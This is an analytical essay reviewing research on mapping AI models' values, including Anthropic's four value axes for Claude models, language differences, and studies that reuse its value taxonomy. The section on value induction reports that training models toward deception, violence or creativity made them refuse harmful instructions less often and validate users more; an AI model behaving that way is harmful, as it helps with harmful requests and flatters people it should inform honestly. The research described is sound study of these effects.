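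The next best formula contrasts warmth and accuracy with encouragement and rigor. Reply 3 scores +2, reply 4 scores −2 and the others score 0, for a spread of 8. Together, the two formulas account for all the variation in the table, so the first accounts for 16/24, or two-thirds, of it. An investigator who keeps only the first axis can't distinguish replies 3 and 4, which have the same score on that axis although the only value they share is helpfulness.

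Helpfulness, the most common value in the 2025 counts, gets no weight because it appears in every reply and so can't distinguish one conversation from another.

These are the values with the most weight on Anthropic's four axes:

| Axis | At the first end | At the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
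| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

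On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average, so a fairly small set of values accounts for most of the axis.

Some of these groups are nearly lists of synonyms. "Responsibility", "responsible communication" and "responsible guidance" have separate entries, and a labelling model that ticks one will probably tick the others. The resulting co-occurrence comes from the checklist as much as from Claude. If the researchers had merged the three when grouping values by hand, the caution end of the axis would have had less weight. If they had kept five kinds of playfulness separate, there might have been a playfulness axis. The hand-grouping can therefore affect which axes emerge.

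The investigators also choose how many axes to keep. Principal component analysis can produce about as many axes as there are values, each capturing less of the variation than the one before, and Anthropic kept four. Four axes pointing in other directions could summarise the same labels equally well, as the later section on latent-dimension models of disagreement explains.

### What the controls take out

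People ask Opus and Sonnet for different things, and people writing in Russian and Hindi may also make different requests. To avoid mistaking differences in requests for differences in Claude, the researchers controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed.

The usual way to do this is to estimate how often a value would be expected in that kind of conversation, then analyse only the differences from that figure. Suppose Claude expresses warmth in 70% of conversations about bereavement and 20% of those about tax. A warm reply would then count as +0.3 in a conversation about bereavement and +0.8 in one about tax, where warmth is less expected.

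Controls like these are necessary for a fair comparison, but they remove the most interesting patterns from 2025, such as the link between "healthy boundaries" and relationship advice. They leave only the ways Claude varies when the subject is held constant, which may be why the axes mostly describe manner (how warm, thorough, careful and sure of itself Claude is). Few of the values in the table above would count as values under Schwartz's definition.

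The controls are probably incomplete too. Two conversations can both be about "career advice" while one user is anxious and the other is showing off. Anthropic suggests that age, profession and region could affect Claude's values through the tone and style of users' writing, and labels for task and topic would miss much of that.

### Fifteen per cent

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder makes clear that this is 15% of the variation left after the controls, not of all the differences between conversations.

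The four axes capture 15% of the variation, around a dozen times the 1.2% (4/339) they would capture if all 339 values varied equally and were unrelated. So there are real regularities in the labels, although the synonyms account for some of them. One axis captured 67% in the invented table, but only four values varied in that table.

The other 85% is probably a mixture. Some of it must come from further patterns that would have shown up as a fifth or a twentieth axis. Some will come from values that matter in particular situations without varying with many others; "patient autonomy" might be one. A good part is likely to be noise, because the labelling model has to answer yes or no 339 times per conversation, and many of those answers could have gone either way. The 15% figure isn't enough to work out how much belongs to each.

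Anthropic proposes running value profiles before and after a model's release to catch unexpected shifts. A shift along one of the four axes would be easy to see, but a model that became more willing to flatter political leaders, for example, might not move on any of them.

### Are the ends really opposites?

On two of the axes, more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor. But The Decoder reports that the two ends of each of the other two axes could appear together in the same conversation, depth with brevity and candor with execution.

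Two compatible groups of values can end up at opposite ends of an axis. One way this can happen is that principal component analysis requires each axis to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Once the first axes have captured the strongest patterns, the strongest remaining contrast may be between two such groups.

The score for such an axis is hard to interpret on its own, because a reply with plenty of both depth and brevity scores about zero, as does a reply with neither. The name "brevity" is also a little misleading, because that end of the axis includes compliance, accommodation and respect for preferences. Anthropic describes it as doing only what was asked, which a long reply could also do.

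Every position on an axis is relative to the sample average, so a model can lean towards one end without lacking the other. A model that leans towards rigor, for example, could still be warm in most of its conversations. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be warm, cautious and honest all at once.

### Three models

For each model, the researchers averaged the positions of all its conversations and expressed the result in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical distance of a single conversation from the overall average.

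| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigor | towards rigor |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

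It is hard to tell from numbers like these how the models behave, so the researchers also looked at the short description that the labelling model wrote each time it marked a value as present. They grouped similar descriptions to see what each model did differently. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, matched their tone, joked, and comforted them without judgement. Opus 4.6 got straight to the point and stayed within the request. Opus 4.7 pushed back on false assumptions, warned of risks without being asked, criticised users' work candidly and admitted its own errors. If asked about the start-up offer, Opus 4.7 would be the most likely of the three to point out that the company might fail, and Sonnet 4.6 would be the most likely to tell the user that she was thinking about it the right way.

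"Likeliest" is meant weakly here, since Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations. The largest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If positions on that axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The model accounts for (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²)/3, or about 3%, of the variation on this axis, and the four axes together account for only 15% of the total variation.

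Chance still could not plausibly produce these differences, because each model's average comes from about 103,000 conversations and is precise to within roughly 0.003 standard deviations. The choice of model hardly predicts the next reply a single user will get, but it could matter over millions of conversations.

The first and third rows of the table are nearly identical. The two older models lean towards deference and brevity by almost the same amounts, and Opus 4.7 leans just as far the other way on both. The two axes also share two of their most heavily weighted values, accommodation and respect for preferences. For these three models, the two axes may therefore be measuring the same difference.

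The other doubt is about Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor. The models contributed equal shares, so their positions on an axis should add up to about zero, as they do for deference (0.14 + 0.09 − 0.24) and brevity (0.14 + 0.08 − 0.23). On the second axis, that would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly behind Opus 4.6 at 0.10.

### Do the profiles match the models' reputations?

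Anthropic's main argument for the method is that its profiles match people's earlier impressions of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Anthropic's staff had described Opus 4.7 as more transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as briefer. The company's launch post for Sonnet 4.6 had called it warm, honest and prosocial. The researchers conclude that the method measures real features of the models' behavior.

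The Decoder objects that the profiles largely match descriptions Anthropic had published, so the agreement is not an independent check. This seems right about the staff and the launch post, because the people who trained a model to be warm expected it to be warm, and people at the same company grouped the values and named the axes. The match is also selective. The description of Sonnet 4.6 included "honest", but Anthropic reports no lean towards candor for that model, even though honesty is one of the main values at the candor end of the fourth axis.

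The users' comments are better evidence, since users took no part in the labelling. But Anthropic mentions only one such impression, and a fitting comment is easy to find once the result is known. A more convincing test would be to show people pairs of replies without the models' names, ask which is warmer or more cautious, and compare their answers with the axes.

As in 2025, Claude was judging Claude, but the problem is milder here. If Sonnet 4.6 applied the "warmth" label too readily to all three models, their average would rise but the comparison between them would still hold. A bias would distort the profiles only if it affected the models differently, which is possible because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models it labelled. It might, for instance, treat its own level of friendliness as normal and tick "warmth" less readily for itself.

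### Twenty languages

| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Hindi, then Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. In Dutch, it admitted its errors more often. English and Arabic fall on opposite sides of all four axes.

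The languages differ most on the warmth/rigor and candor/execution axes, while the models differ more on deference/caution and depth/brevity. This is mildly reassuring about the method, because a single labelling bias would be more likely to show up on the same axes in both comparisons.

Bias in the labelling model is harder to rule out here, though. Hindi speakers must choose between formal and familiar words for "you", and Arabic has many set phrases of goodwill. The labelling model might label a reply as warm when a native speaker would find it merely polite. Claude's Hindi replies might then be no warmer than its English ones, and the difference would come from how the model labels Hindi.

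To check whether the labelling model treats languages differently, Anthropic translated 800 conversations into eight languages. Translation keeps the content the same, so any systematic change in the labels points to the labelling model. The Decoder notes that Anthropic still does not rule out some remaining bias, and two limits of the test justify that caution. It covered eight languages, while the study covered 20. A translated reply also tends to keep the manners of the original, so an English reply translated into Hindi probably has fewer courtesies than one Claude wrote in Hindi. The test is therefore better at showing whether the labelling model reacts to the language itself than whether it misreads those courtesies.

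If the differences are real, they could come from training. Anthropic has much more data in some languages than in others, and its efforts to give Claude consistent values may have worked best in the languages with the most data. The kind of text also varies, and one language may be represented mainly by professional writing. Or Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, which many users would want. Anthropic doesn't know which explanation is right, or how much of the variation is desirable. It gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good the plan is.

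That example is about how Claude frames its verdict. An outside test suggests that the verdict itself may not change. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. Given a cultural context, Claude changed its framing but kept its substantive positions. The test mentioned cultures rather than using their languages, so it does not settle how Claude behaves in Hindi. But the result fits the view that the four axes mostly measure manner. Someone who asks in Arabic about the start-up offer may get the same advice as someone who asks in English, in a gentler tone.

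### Four axes and five categories

The four axes from 2026 are not a revision of Anthropic's five categories from 2025, because the two sets group values differently. The 2025 categories are based on meaning, so practical values belong together because they concern similar things. The axes group values by co-occurrence, which means that values belong together if Claude tends to express them in the same conversations, whatever they mean.

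The axes can easily group values differently than sorting by meaning would. Brevity and depth both concern how much to explain, so someone sorting by meaning might well put them in the same category, but they are at opposite ends of an axis. Efficiency and transparency have little in common in meaning, but both help define the rigor end of an axis. Transparency also helps define candor, so it belongs to two axes, whereas each value had exactly one place in the 2025 taxonomy.

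Categories and counts show what kinds of values Claude expresses and how often. The axes are better for comparing models, since they leave out values that never vary. The two results can't confirm each other because both start from the same 3,307 labels. Any kind of value that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlooked in February 2025 would be missing from both.

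## Experiments that reuse the Claude taxonomy to test and train models

A set of categories can describe one batch of conversations well but be useless for anything else. One way to check is to test whether the categories predict something new. For example, if "personal agency" and "professional growth" belong together, training a model to express one might also make it express the other. Three teams have used Anthropic's 2025 taxonomy of 3,307 values in experiments on training and testing models, but only one scored the categories themselves.

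Good predictions wouldn't show that the list is complete or neutral. A list of ten diseases could help a doctor predict how patients with those diseases will fare, even if it omits others.

### When training on one value changes others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied what else changes when a developer trains a model to follow a single value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting the approach a user has chosen. They trained four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families on one value at a time, using either 4,000 preference pairs per value or 5,000 synthetic conversations. Public datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values, so the comparison covers the effects of training on those 49.

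To measure the effects, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. A language model judged how far each action followed a given value, and the average gave a score between 0 and 1. If a is a value's score before the model was trained on some other value, and a′ is its score afterwards, the spillover G is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

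Suppose a model scores 0.4 on respecting the user's approach. If training on honest feedback raises that to 0.7, the model has closed half of the remaining gap and G is 0.5. If the score drops to 0.2, G is −0.5. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on preference pairs, the target value gained 0.33 on average, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much.

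They then tried to predict the spillover before any training, on the assumption that similar values would affect each other more. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match in order). Persona vectors worked much better. A persona vector is the average difference in a model's internal activations between responses it writes for a value and responses it writes against it. The best methods that used activations reached 0.45. No similarity measure could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while spillover can be stronger in one direction than the other.

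So two values can have similar meanings but respond quite differently to training. This is a limitation of the 2025 taxonomy, which groups values by meaning.

### The 2025 categories against two rivals

Liu and colleagues next built a taxonomy of their own out of the old one. They took the 266 clusters one level above the individual labels and used a language-model prompt to rewrite each as a definition of 10 to 25 words. It had to describe something an assistant visibly does in a reply and could plausibly fail to do. A cluster about patients' autonomy might become "leaving medical decisions to the patient after explaining the options", to make up an example. They computed a persona vector for each definition and clustered the vectors into four groups:

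- attunement (healthy relationships and emotional growth)
- rigor (careful reasoning and good execution)
- stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties)
- integrity (professional norms and truth-seeking)

They call the result ValueMap. To test it, they sorted the 49 trained values into its groups and checked whether values in the same group had similar spillover. They did the same with the 2025 categories and with LitmusValues, a set of 16 categories that draws on psychological theories of human values. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a grouping beats random groupings with the same group sizes. The last column assumes the random scores follow a bell curve.

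| Grouping | Score | Random groupings that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | 2.61 | about 1 in 200 |
| LitmusValues | 1.62 | about 1 in 20 |
| 2025 categories | 0.95 | about 1 in 6 |

The 2025 categories, which were derived from data, did only a little better than chance and worse than a set rooted in theory.

This is a fairly harsh test, since Huang and colleagues built their categories to describe conversations and did not claim they would predict the effects of training. Liu and colleagues also had to decide where the constitution's values belonged in a taxonomy made from other material. ValueMap had an advantage, because persona vectors had already predicted the same spillover well. Still, it predicted the effects in models other than the one it came from, which is a real success.

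The boundaries between ValueMap's groups are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen-3-8B, the distances between the 266 values were similar (a correlation of 0.82), but the groups differed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the two versions of ValueMap scored 0.24, and ValueMap and the 2025 categories scored 0.10. Apparently, many values lie near a border between groups, and which side they fall on depends on the model.

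Liu and colleagues reworded the 266 entries but kept all of them, and they didn't try building ValueMap from a different list. Their result therefore supports regrouping the entries, but it can't show that conversations with Claude supplied the right entries.

### Fifteen values and their side effects

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, borrowed the 2025 method more than the list. They gave Huang and colleagues' extraction prompt to a small Mistral model in place of Claude, and had it name the values in both responses of every preference pair in four public datasets. From its labels they picked 15 values:

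- empathy, honesty, fairness, justice, legality, privacy, discretion and open-mindedness
- creativity, curiosity, humor, engagement and personalization
- deception and violence, to see what they do to safety

Each value had to appear in only one of the two responses in at least 500 pairs. It also had to be classed as social, protective or personal in the 2025 taxonomy. That rule excluded practical and epistemic values, which account for more than half of the labels Claude received in 2025.

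For each value, the researchers trained eight open models to prefer whichever response expressed it. When training for humor, for example, they reversed the original annotator's choice if the annotator had rejected the funnier response. They also tried instructing the models to express the value, both without the training and combined with it. The same Mistral model chose the training data and counted the values in the results, so any quirk in its labels would affect both the training and the measurements.

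They did check its labels against people, and more strictly than Huang and colleagues had. Three annotators read each of 100 responses per value and saw four labels, the supposed value and three distractors. They could choose all of them or none. Even when one annotator out of three was enough to confirm the label, the results varied enormously:

| Value | Responses where an annotator confirmed the label |
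|---|---|
| violence | 99% |
| honesty | 84% |
| creativity | 73% |
| curiosity | 54% |
| empathy | 38% |

The average was 77%, and in 46% of the examples the three annotators had no label in common. The 98.8% agreement in the 2025 study came from reviewers who judged a finished list. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and texts differ too, but one would expect a harder check to give a lower figure. Arora and colleagues think annotators overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot and notice it only when a response goes further than usual. If so, the least certain labels are those for everyday virtues, which rank highest in the 2025 study.

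There were three kinds of side effects. First, models pushed towards one value also expressed related ones, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. Second, models refused harmful instructions more often when pushed towards empathy, honesty or legality, and less often when pushed towards violence or deception. Creativity reduced refusals even more than violence did. Third, the models used more humanlike language whatever the value, and in particular they showed more empathy and validated users more. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

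It is unclear how much of this comes from training. In Mistral's chat model, the chosen value appeared in 2.8% of replies at the start, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The researchers measured refusals and humanlike language in models that had received both, so those results may come mostly from the instruction.

The third effect probably comes from something the fifteen values share, such as the datasets or the instruction to express a value at all, because values as different as empathy and violence all made a model more validating. Arora and colleagues compared their models with the originals, but training another set of models on random pairs from the same datasets would have helped to separate the two explanations. A value's name was a decent guide to how training on it affected refusals, except for creativity, but a poor guide to its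 effect on validation.

### Pairs of values as test questions

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (this is a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment). They looked for places where a model spec, a developer's document on how its models should behave, contradicts itself or is too vague to settle a case.

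The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values. Each value therefore came up in about 90 pairs on average, and a rare one like "filial piety" was as likely to appear as "helpfulness". Three language models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, turned each pair into a request in which the two values conflict, then wrote two versions of it, each favouring one of the values. More than 410,000 requests remained after the researchers removed refusals and failed attempts. In one request, which sets "task adherence" against "business optimization", a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

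Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the request's two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the real answers. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. For example, if six models write the paragraph as asked and score 5 on task adherence, while six insist on caveats and score 1, the standard deviation for that value is 2. If all twelve score 3 on business optimization, the standard deviation for that value is 0, so the disagreement for the request is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, and found more than 70,000 such requests.

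They then checked whether disagreement reveals faults in a spec, using OpenAI's, the only detailed one public at the time. Three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
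| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is stronger evidence, because when five different approaches all break the rules, the rules may leave no good option. In one case, a request carried some risk but might have been for legitimate research. Helping broke the spec's safety rules, and refusing broke its instruction to assume good intentions.

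The prediction is useful for deciding where to look, but it is far from reliable in any single case. All five models failed on only 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. The judges weren't very consistent either. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% while OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to vague wording in the spec. That is plausible, but it means that some of the "failures" are matters of interpretation.

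Disagreement between models predicts the failures, and the taxonomy only supplied ideas for the requests. Nobody ran the same procedure with Schwartz's values or with pairs of rules from the spec itself, so it is unclear whether the Claude list is an unusually good source of hard questions or whether any long list of values would have worked.

### A gap that travels with the list

The 3,307 values came from a week of conversations with one company's assistant, and Huang and colleagues warn that this limits how well their findings apply to other AI systems. That limit is easy to forget once the list is in use. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare Claude with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and call it comprehensive mainly because it is much finer than existing specs and earlier datasets. But a list can divide autonomy into four kinds and still omit values from some other part of life. The prompt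 that Liu and colleagues used to rewrite the 266 clusters included an instruction to remove every company and product name, which makes the definitions usable for any assistant but also hides where they came from.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study of models that argue about who is at fault, uses the taxonomy more carefully. The researchers narrowed it to values that suited moral reasoning, and stressed that the taxonomy reflects what people favour in a chatbot, as seen in a single family of models.

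Suppose the list had no entry for saving face (protecting someone from public embarrassment), perhaps because few people raised it with Claude that week or because the labelling model classed it as "respect". Anthropic's later checklist of 339 values would then lack it too, and the omission would affect each of the three experiments differently.

In the stress test, no pair of values would include saving face, so no request would be written to test it. A model might still bring it up, and Zhang and colleagues had a step that could catch this: Claude 4 Opus named, in its own words, the values that set each model's answers apart. But they then matched every name to the nearest of the taxonomy's 26 broader categories. Saving face might end up under "emotional depth", a category they found more often in Gemini and Grok than in the other models. The results would then seem to show a model expressing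 more of a value that Claude also has, even if Claude lacked saving face altogether.

Gaps in the taxonomy affect Arora and colleagues' work the least, because their labelling model could describe values in any words. It could identify saving face in a preference pair, or as a side effect of training on something else. But they could not easily have chosen saving face as one of their fifteen values, because the taxonomy has no category for it.

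In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ValueMap would not include saving face. The test would be unlikely to show this omission because its values come from Anthropic's constitution, which, like ValueMap, describes what Anthropic wants from Claude. So ValueMap's score would probably stay close to 2.61.

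## Value factors from model-written text and everyday dilemmas

Two other teams collected value words without starting from Anthropic's list, so they did not inherit its gaps. One team used text that language models had written, and the other used problems that people had posted on Reddit. If they had arrived at the same broad categories as Anthropic, it would be harder to attribute those categories to one company's chatbot.

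### The lexical hypothesis

According to the lexical hypothesis, the differences between people that matter most in daily life end up as words in their language. For example, a community that often needs to distinguish people who keep promises from people who don't will eventually have a word like "reliable". If so, a dictionary is a rough inventory of human traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert sorted more than 18,000 such words, and Raymond Cattell later applied factor analysis to a reduced list. This work led to the Big Five, the standard model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The early sorting was manual, and Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) point out in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* that the sorters, mostly Americans, may have let their own views influence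 it.

Psychologists have since done the same for values. They collect value words from dictionaries, remove duplicates, ask people how much each value matters to them, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used text written by models instead of dictionaries, and models instead of people as the respondents.

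### Five factors from 693 subjects

Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Collect. They took material from four existing sources, including models' answers to requests for advice and responses from a safety dataset. For most of it, one language model cut the text into short statements that express a value, such as a preference for creative work over structured work, and another named the values behind each statement. This produced 1,183 different value words.
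2. Filter. When two words overlapped in wording or meaning, they kept the more frequent one. "Well-being" survived and "health" did not. The filter left 123 words.
3. Score. A model wrote one request for advice for each word, usually a dilemma. Then 33 models answered all 123 requests under each of 21 instructions, which gave 693 "subjects". An evaluator model judged how far each subject's answers supported or opposed each value.
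4. Extract. Principal component analysis looked for values whose scores rose and fell together across the 693 subjects.

A plot of the variation that each factor explained bent at the fifth or sixth factor. Ye and colleagues kept five factors because these were reliable, and dropped 31 values that did not fit clearly.

| Factor | Values in it | Values that fit it best | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
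| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.72 |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the values in a factor correlate with each other. All five factors pass the usual minimum of 0.7, but the researchers had removed some values partly to achieve this. Risk-Taking also includes five values that count against it (stability, conformity, safety, comfort and tradition), so it is a scale from caution to adventure.

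To check that 123 words were enough, Ye and colleagues counted how many applied to each of 512 real conversations between people and chatbots. The average was 47.6, which they take as a sign of good coverage. But Claude's replies in Anthropic's 2025 study received about four labels per conversation. An evaluator that finds nearly 48 values in an ordinary chat is applying the words loosely, so almost any long list would have passed this test.

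One of the 21 instructions was the default "You are a helpful assistant", and the other 20 steered the model towards values from Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the factors, because telling a model to value power doesn't determine how power relates to other values, such as self-direction. The argument is only partly convincing, because principal component analysis picks out the largest differences between subjects, and the instructions created many of those differences. If some subjects are told to value tradition and others excitement, a contrast between caution and adventure is likely to appear whatever the models are like by default.

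The correlations with Schwartz's values fit this suspicion. Risk-Taking correlates at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity, both stronger than the "weak to moderate" relation Ye and colleagues describe. Social Responsibility correlates at 0.65 with benevolence, and Self-Competence at 0.66 with achievement. Rationality is the exception, with no correlation above 0.47. None of Schwartz's ten values is about logic or evidence, so the instructions probably did not produce this factor. That makes it the most interesting of the five, although it rests on only four words.

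### Three tests against Schwartz

Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's ten values and the four broader groups he sorts them into: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

| Test | Schwartz's ten | Schwartz's four | The five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural fit: CFI (higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Structural fit: RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
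| Picking the safer of two models | 74% ± 16 | 81% ± 15 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after alignment | −1.40 | – | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after alignment | 2.13 | – | 2.16 |

The test of structural fit fixes in advance which values belong to which factor, then measures how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. The five factors have the best CFI of the three systems but the worst RMSEA, another measure of fit. Psychologists usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, and none of the three reaches it, so none fits well. The comparison also favored the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the measurements and tested them on the other half. For Schwartz's system, an embedding model had to place words such as "punctuality" and "user-centered" under one of his existing headings.

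The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from two models' value scores which model does better on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality were associated with the safer model, and Risk-Taking and Self-Competence with the less safe one. Schwartz's four groups beat the ten values they summarise, which suggests that the classifier had too few models to learn from and did better with fewer inputs. That can't explain why the five factors beat the four groups, but their 6-point lead is smaller than either margin.

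For the alignment test, the researchers used about 16,000 preference pairs to look for a target level of each factor that preferred responses came closer to than rejected ones. The target was the maximum for four factors and the minimum for Risk-Taking. They then trained a model to write responses that matched these targets, and did the same with Schwartz's ten values. The gain in harmlessness may be real, but the paper gives no margins of error, and a difference of 0.03 in helpfulness could easily be chance. The training pushed Self-Competence as high as possible, perhaps because annotators like confident replies, even though this factor had been the strongest sign of an unsafe model.

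The five factors look usable for comparing models, and are probably a little better for this than Schwartz's values. But the tests are too weak to establish that models have these five values rather than some other set.

### 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit

Chen and colleagues took their dilemmas from a collection that Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) built for *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. GPT-3.5 picked out Reddit posts in which someone faced exactly two options. A GPT model then described the options and wrote three costs and three benefits for each. Human checkers reviewed 100 of these dilemmas and judged about 96% of the options and 90% of the costs and benefits accurate. Those 100 dilemmas came from r/Advice, a general forum that Chen and colleagues left out. Their 5,728 posts came from four narrower forums, with more than half from r/AskWomenAdvice.

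GPT-4o then named the most important value behind each option, in one to four words. A choice between moving to a city and staying in a small town became "fulfillment" against "stability". For the woman with the start-up offer, the result might be "growth" against "security". Her wish to stay near her parents would probably be lost, because it supports the same option as keeping a safe job, and each option gets only one value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

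The labels contained 2,288 different values. The researchers arranged them with the algorithm from Anthropic's 2025 study, but they grouped the values with k-means, not a language model, and used GPT-4o only to name the groups. After they merged near-duplicates and reworded unclear names, the four levels held 2,288, 175, 33 and 4 items. For example, "perseverance in love" falls under "loyalty in relationship", then "commitment", then Benevolence & Connection. The other top categories are Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, and Achievement & Impact.

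Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels, and both accepted 92% of them. Like Anthropic's reviewers, they judged labels that had already been assigned. They also sorted 458 of the values into the four top categories themselves. They agreed with each other on 423, and the algorithm matched them on 96.7% of those. Chen and colleagues conclude that four categories cover the material well enough. The test shows that the sorting is sensible, but it couldn't reveal a missing fifth category because the researchers had to put every value into one of the four. Rerunning the analysis with a different number of categories or another labelling model would have tested the hierarchy better.

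### Which values the models favoured

The researchers gave the same dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash and made each model pick an option without explaining. When they swapped the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same. They summarised the choices by giving each value a winning rate, which is the average of how often it beats each of the other values. For example, if growth beats security in 55% of the dilemmas where the two conflict, achievement in 50% and benevolence in 60%, its winning rate is 55%.

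Exploration & Growth had the highest winning rate in all three models, and Benevolence & Connection had the lowest. The gap between them was 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini. Exploration & Growth's lead over Achievement & Impact was not statistically significant in any of the models.

Chen and colleagues worry that such advice, given to millions of people, could gradually favour self-development over care for others. Their data can't show whether the models differ from people here, because no people answered the same questions. The dilemmas themselves may also favour growth. The gap between growth and benevolence was widest in the friendship forum, at about 33 points, and people tend to ask strangers about a friendship when it is going badly. The "benevolent" option may often have meant staying loyal to a friend who treats them poorly, which a sensible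 person might also advise against.

### The three sets side by side

The table matches the top-level categories by their main concern. The matches are loose.

| Concern | Claude conversations | Ye and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Social | Social Responsibility | Benevolence & Connection |
| Safety and order | Protective | Rule-Following; low Risk-Taking | Security & Stability |
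| Growth and freedom | Personal | mostly Risk-Taking | Exploration & Growth |
| Achievement | no separate category | Self-Competence | Achievement & Impact |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Epistemic | Rationality | – |
| Getting work done well | Practical | part of Rule-Following | – |

All three studies have a separate category for concern for other people. Safety and growth also recur, but what they cover differs between studies. Protective values in the Claude taxonomy are largely about keeping other people from harm, while Reddit users who choose security usually want it for themselves. "Personal growth" is grouped with authenticity in the Claude taxonomy and with exploration in the Reddit hierarchy. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, it falls under Social Responsibility, along with accuracy, honesty and work-life balance.

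The categories missing from the Reddit hierarchy are probably absent because of the source text and the unit of analysis. The method is an unlikely cause, since Chen and colleagues grouped values by meaning, as Anthropic did. Claude spends much of its time explaining and drafting, where accuracy and efficiency matter, but people rarely base personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship, on logical consistency. The unit matters too, because a label for a reply can record how the work was done, while a label for an option records only why someone might choose it. Nobody has applied one extraction prompt to both the dilemmas and the models' replies to them, which would separate the effect of the text from that of the unit.

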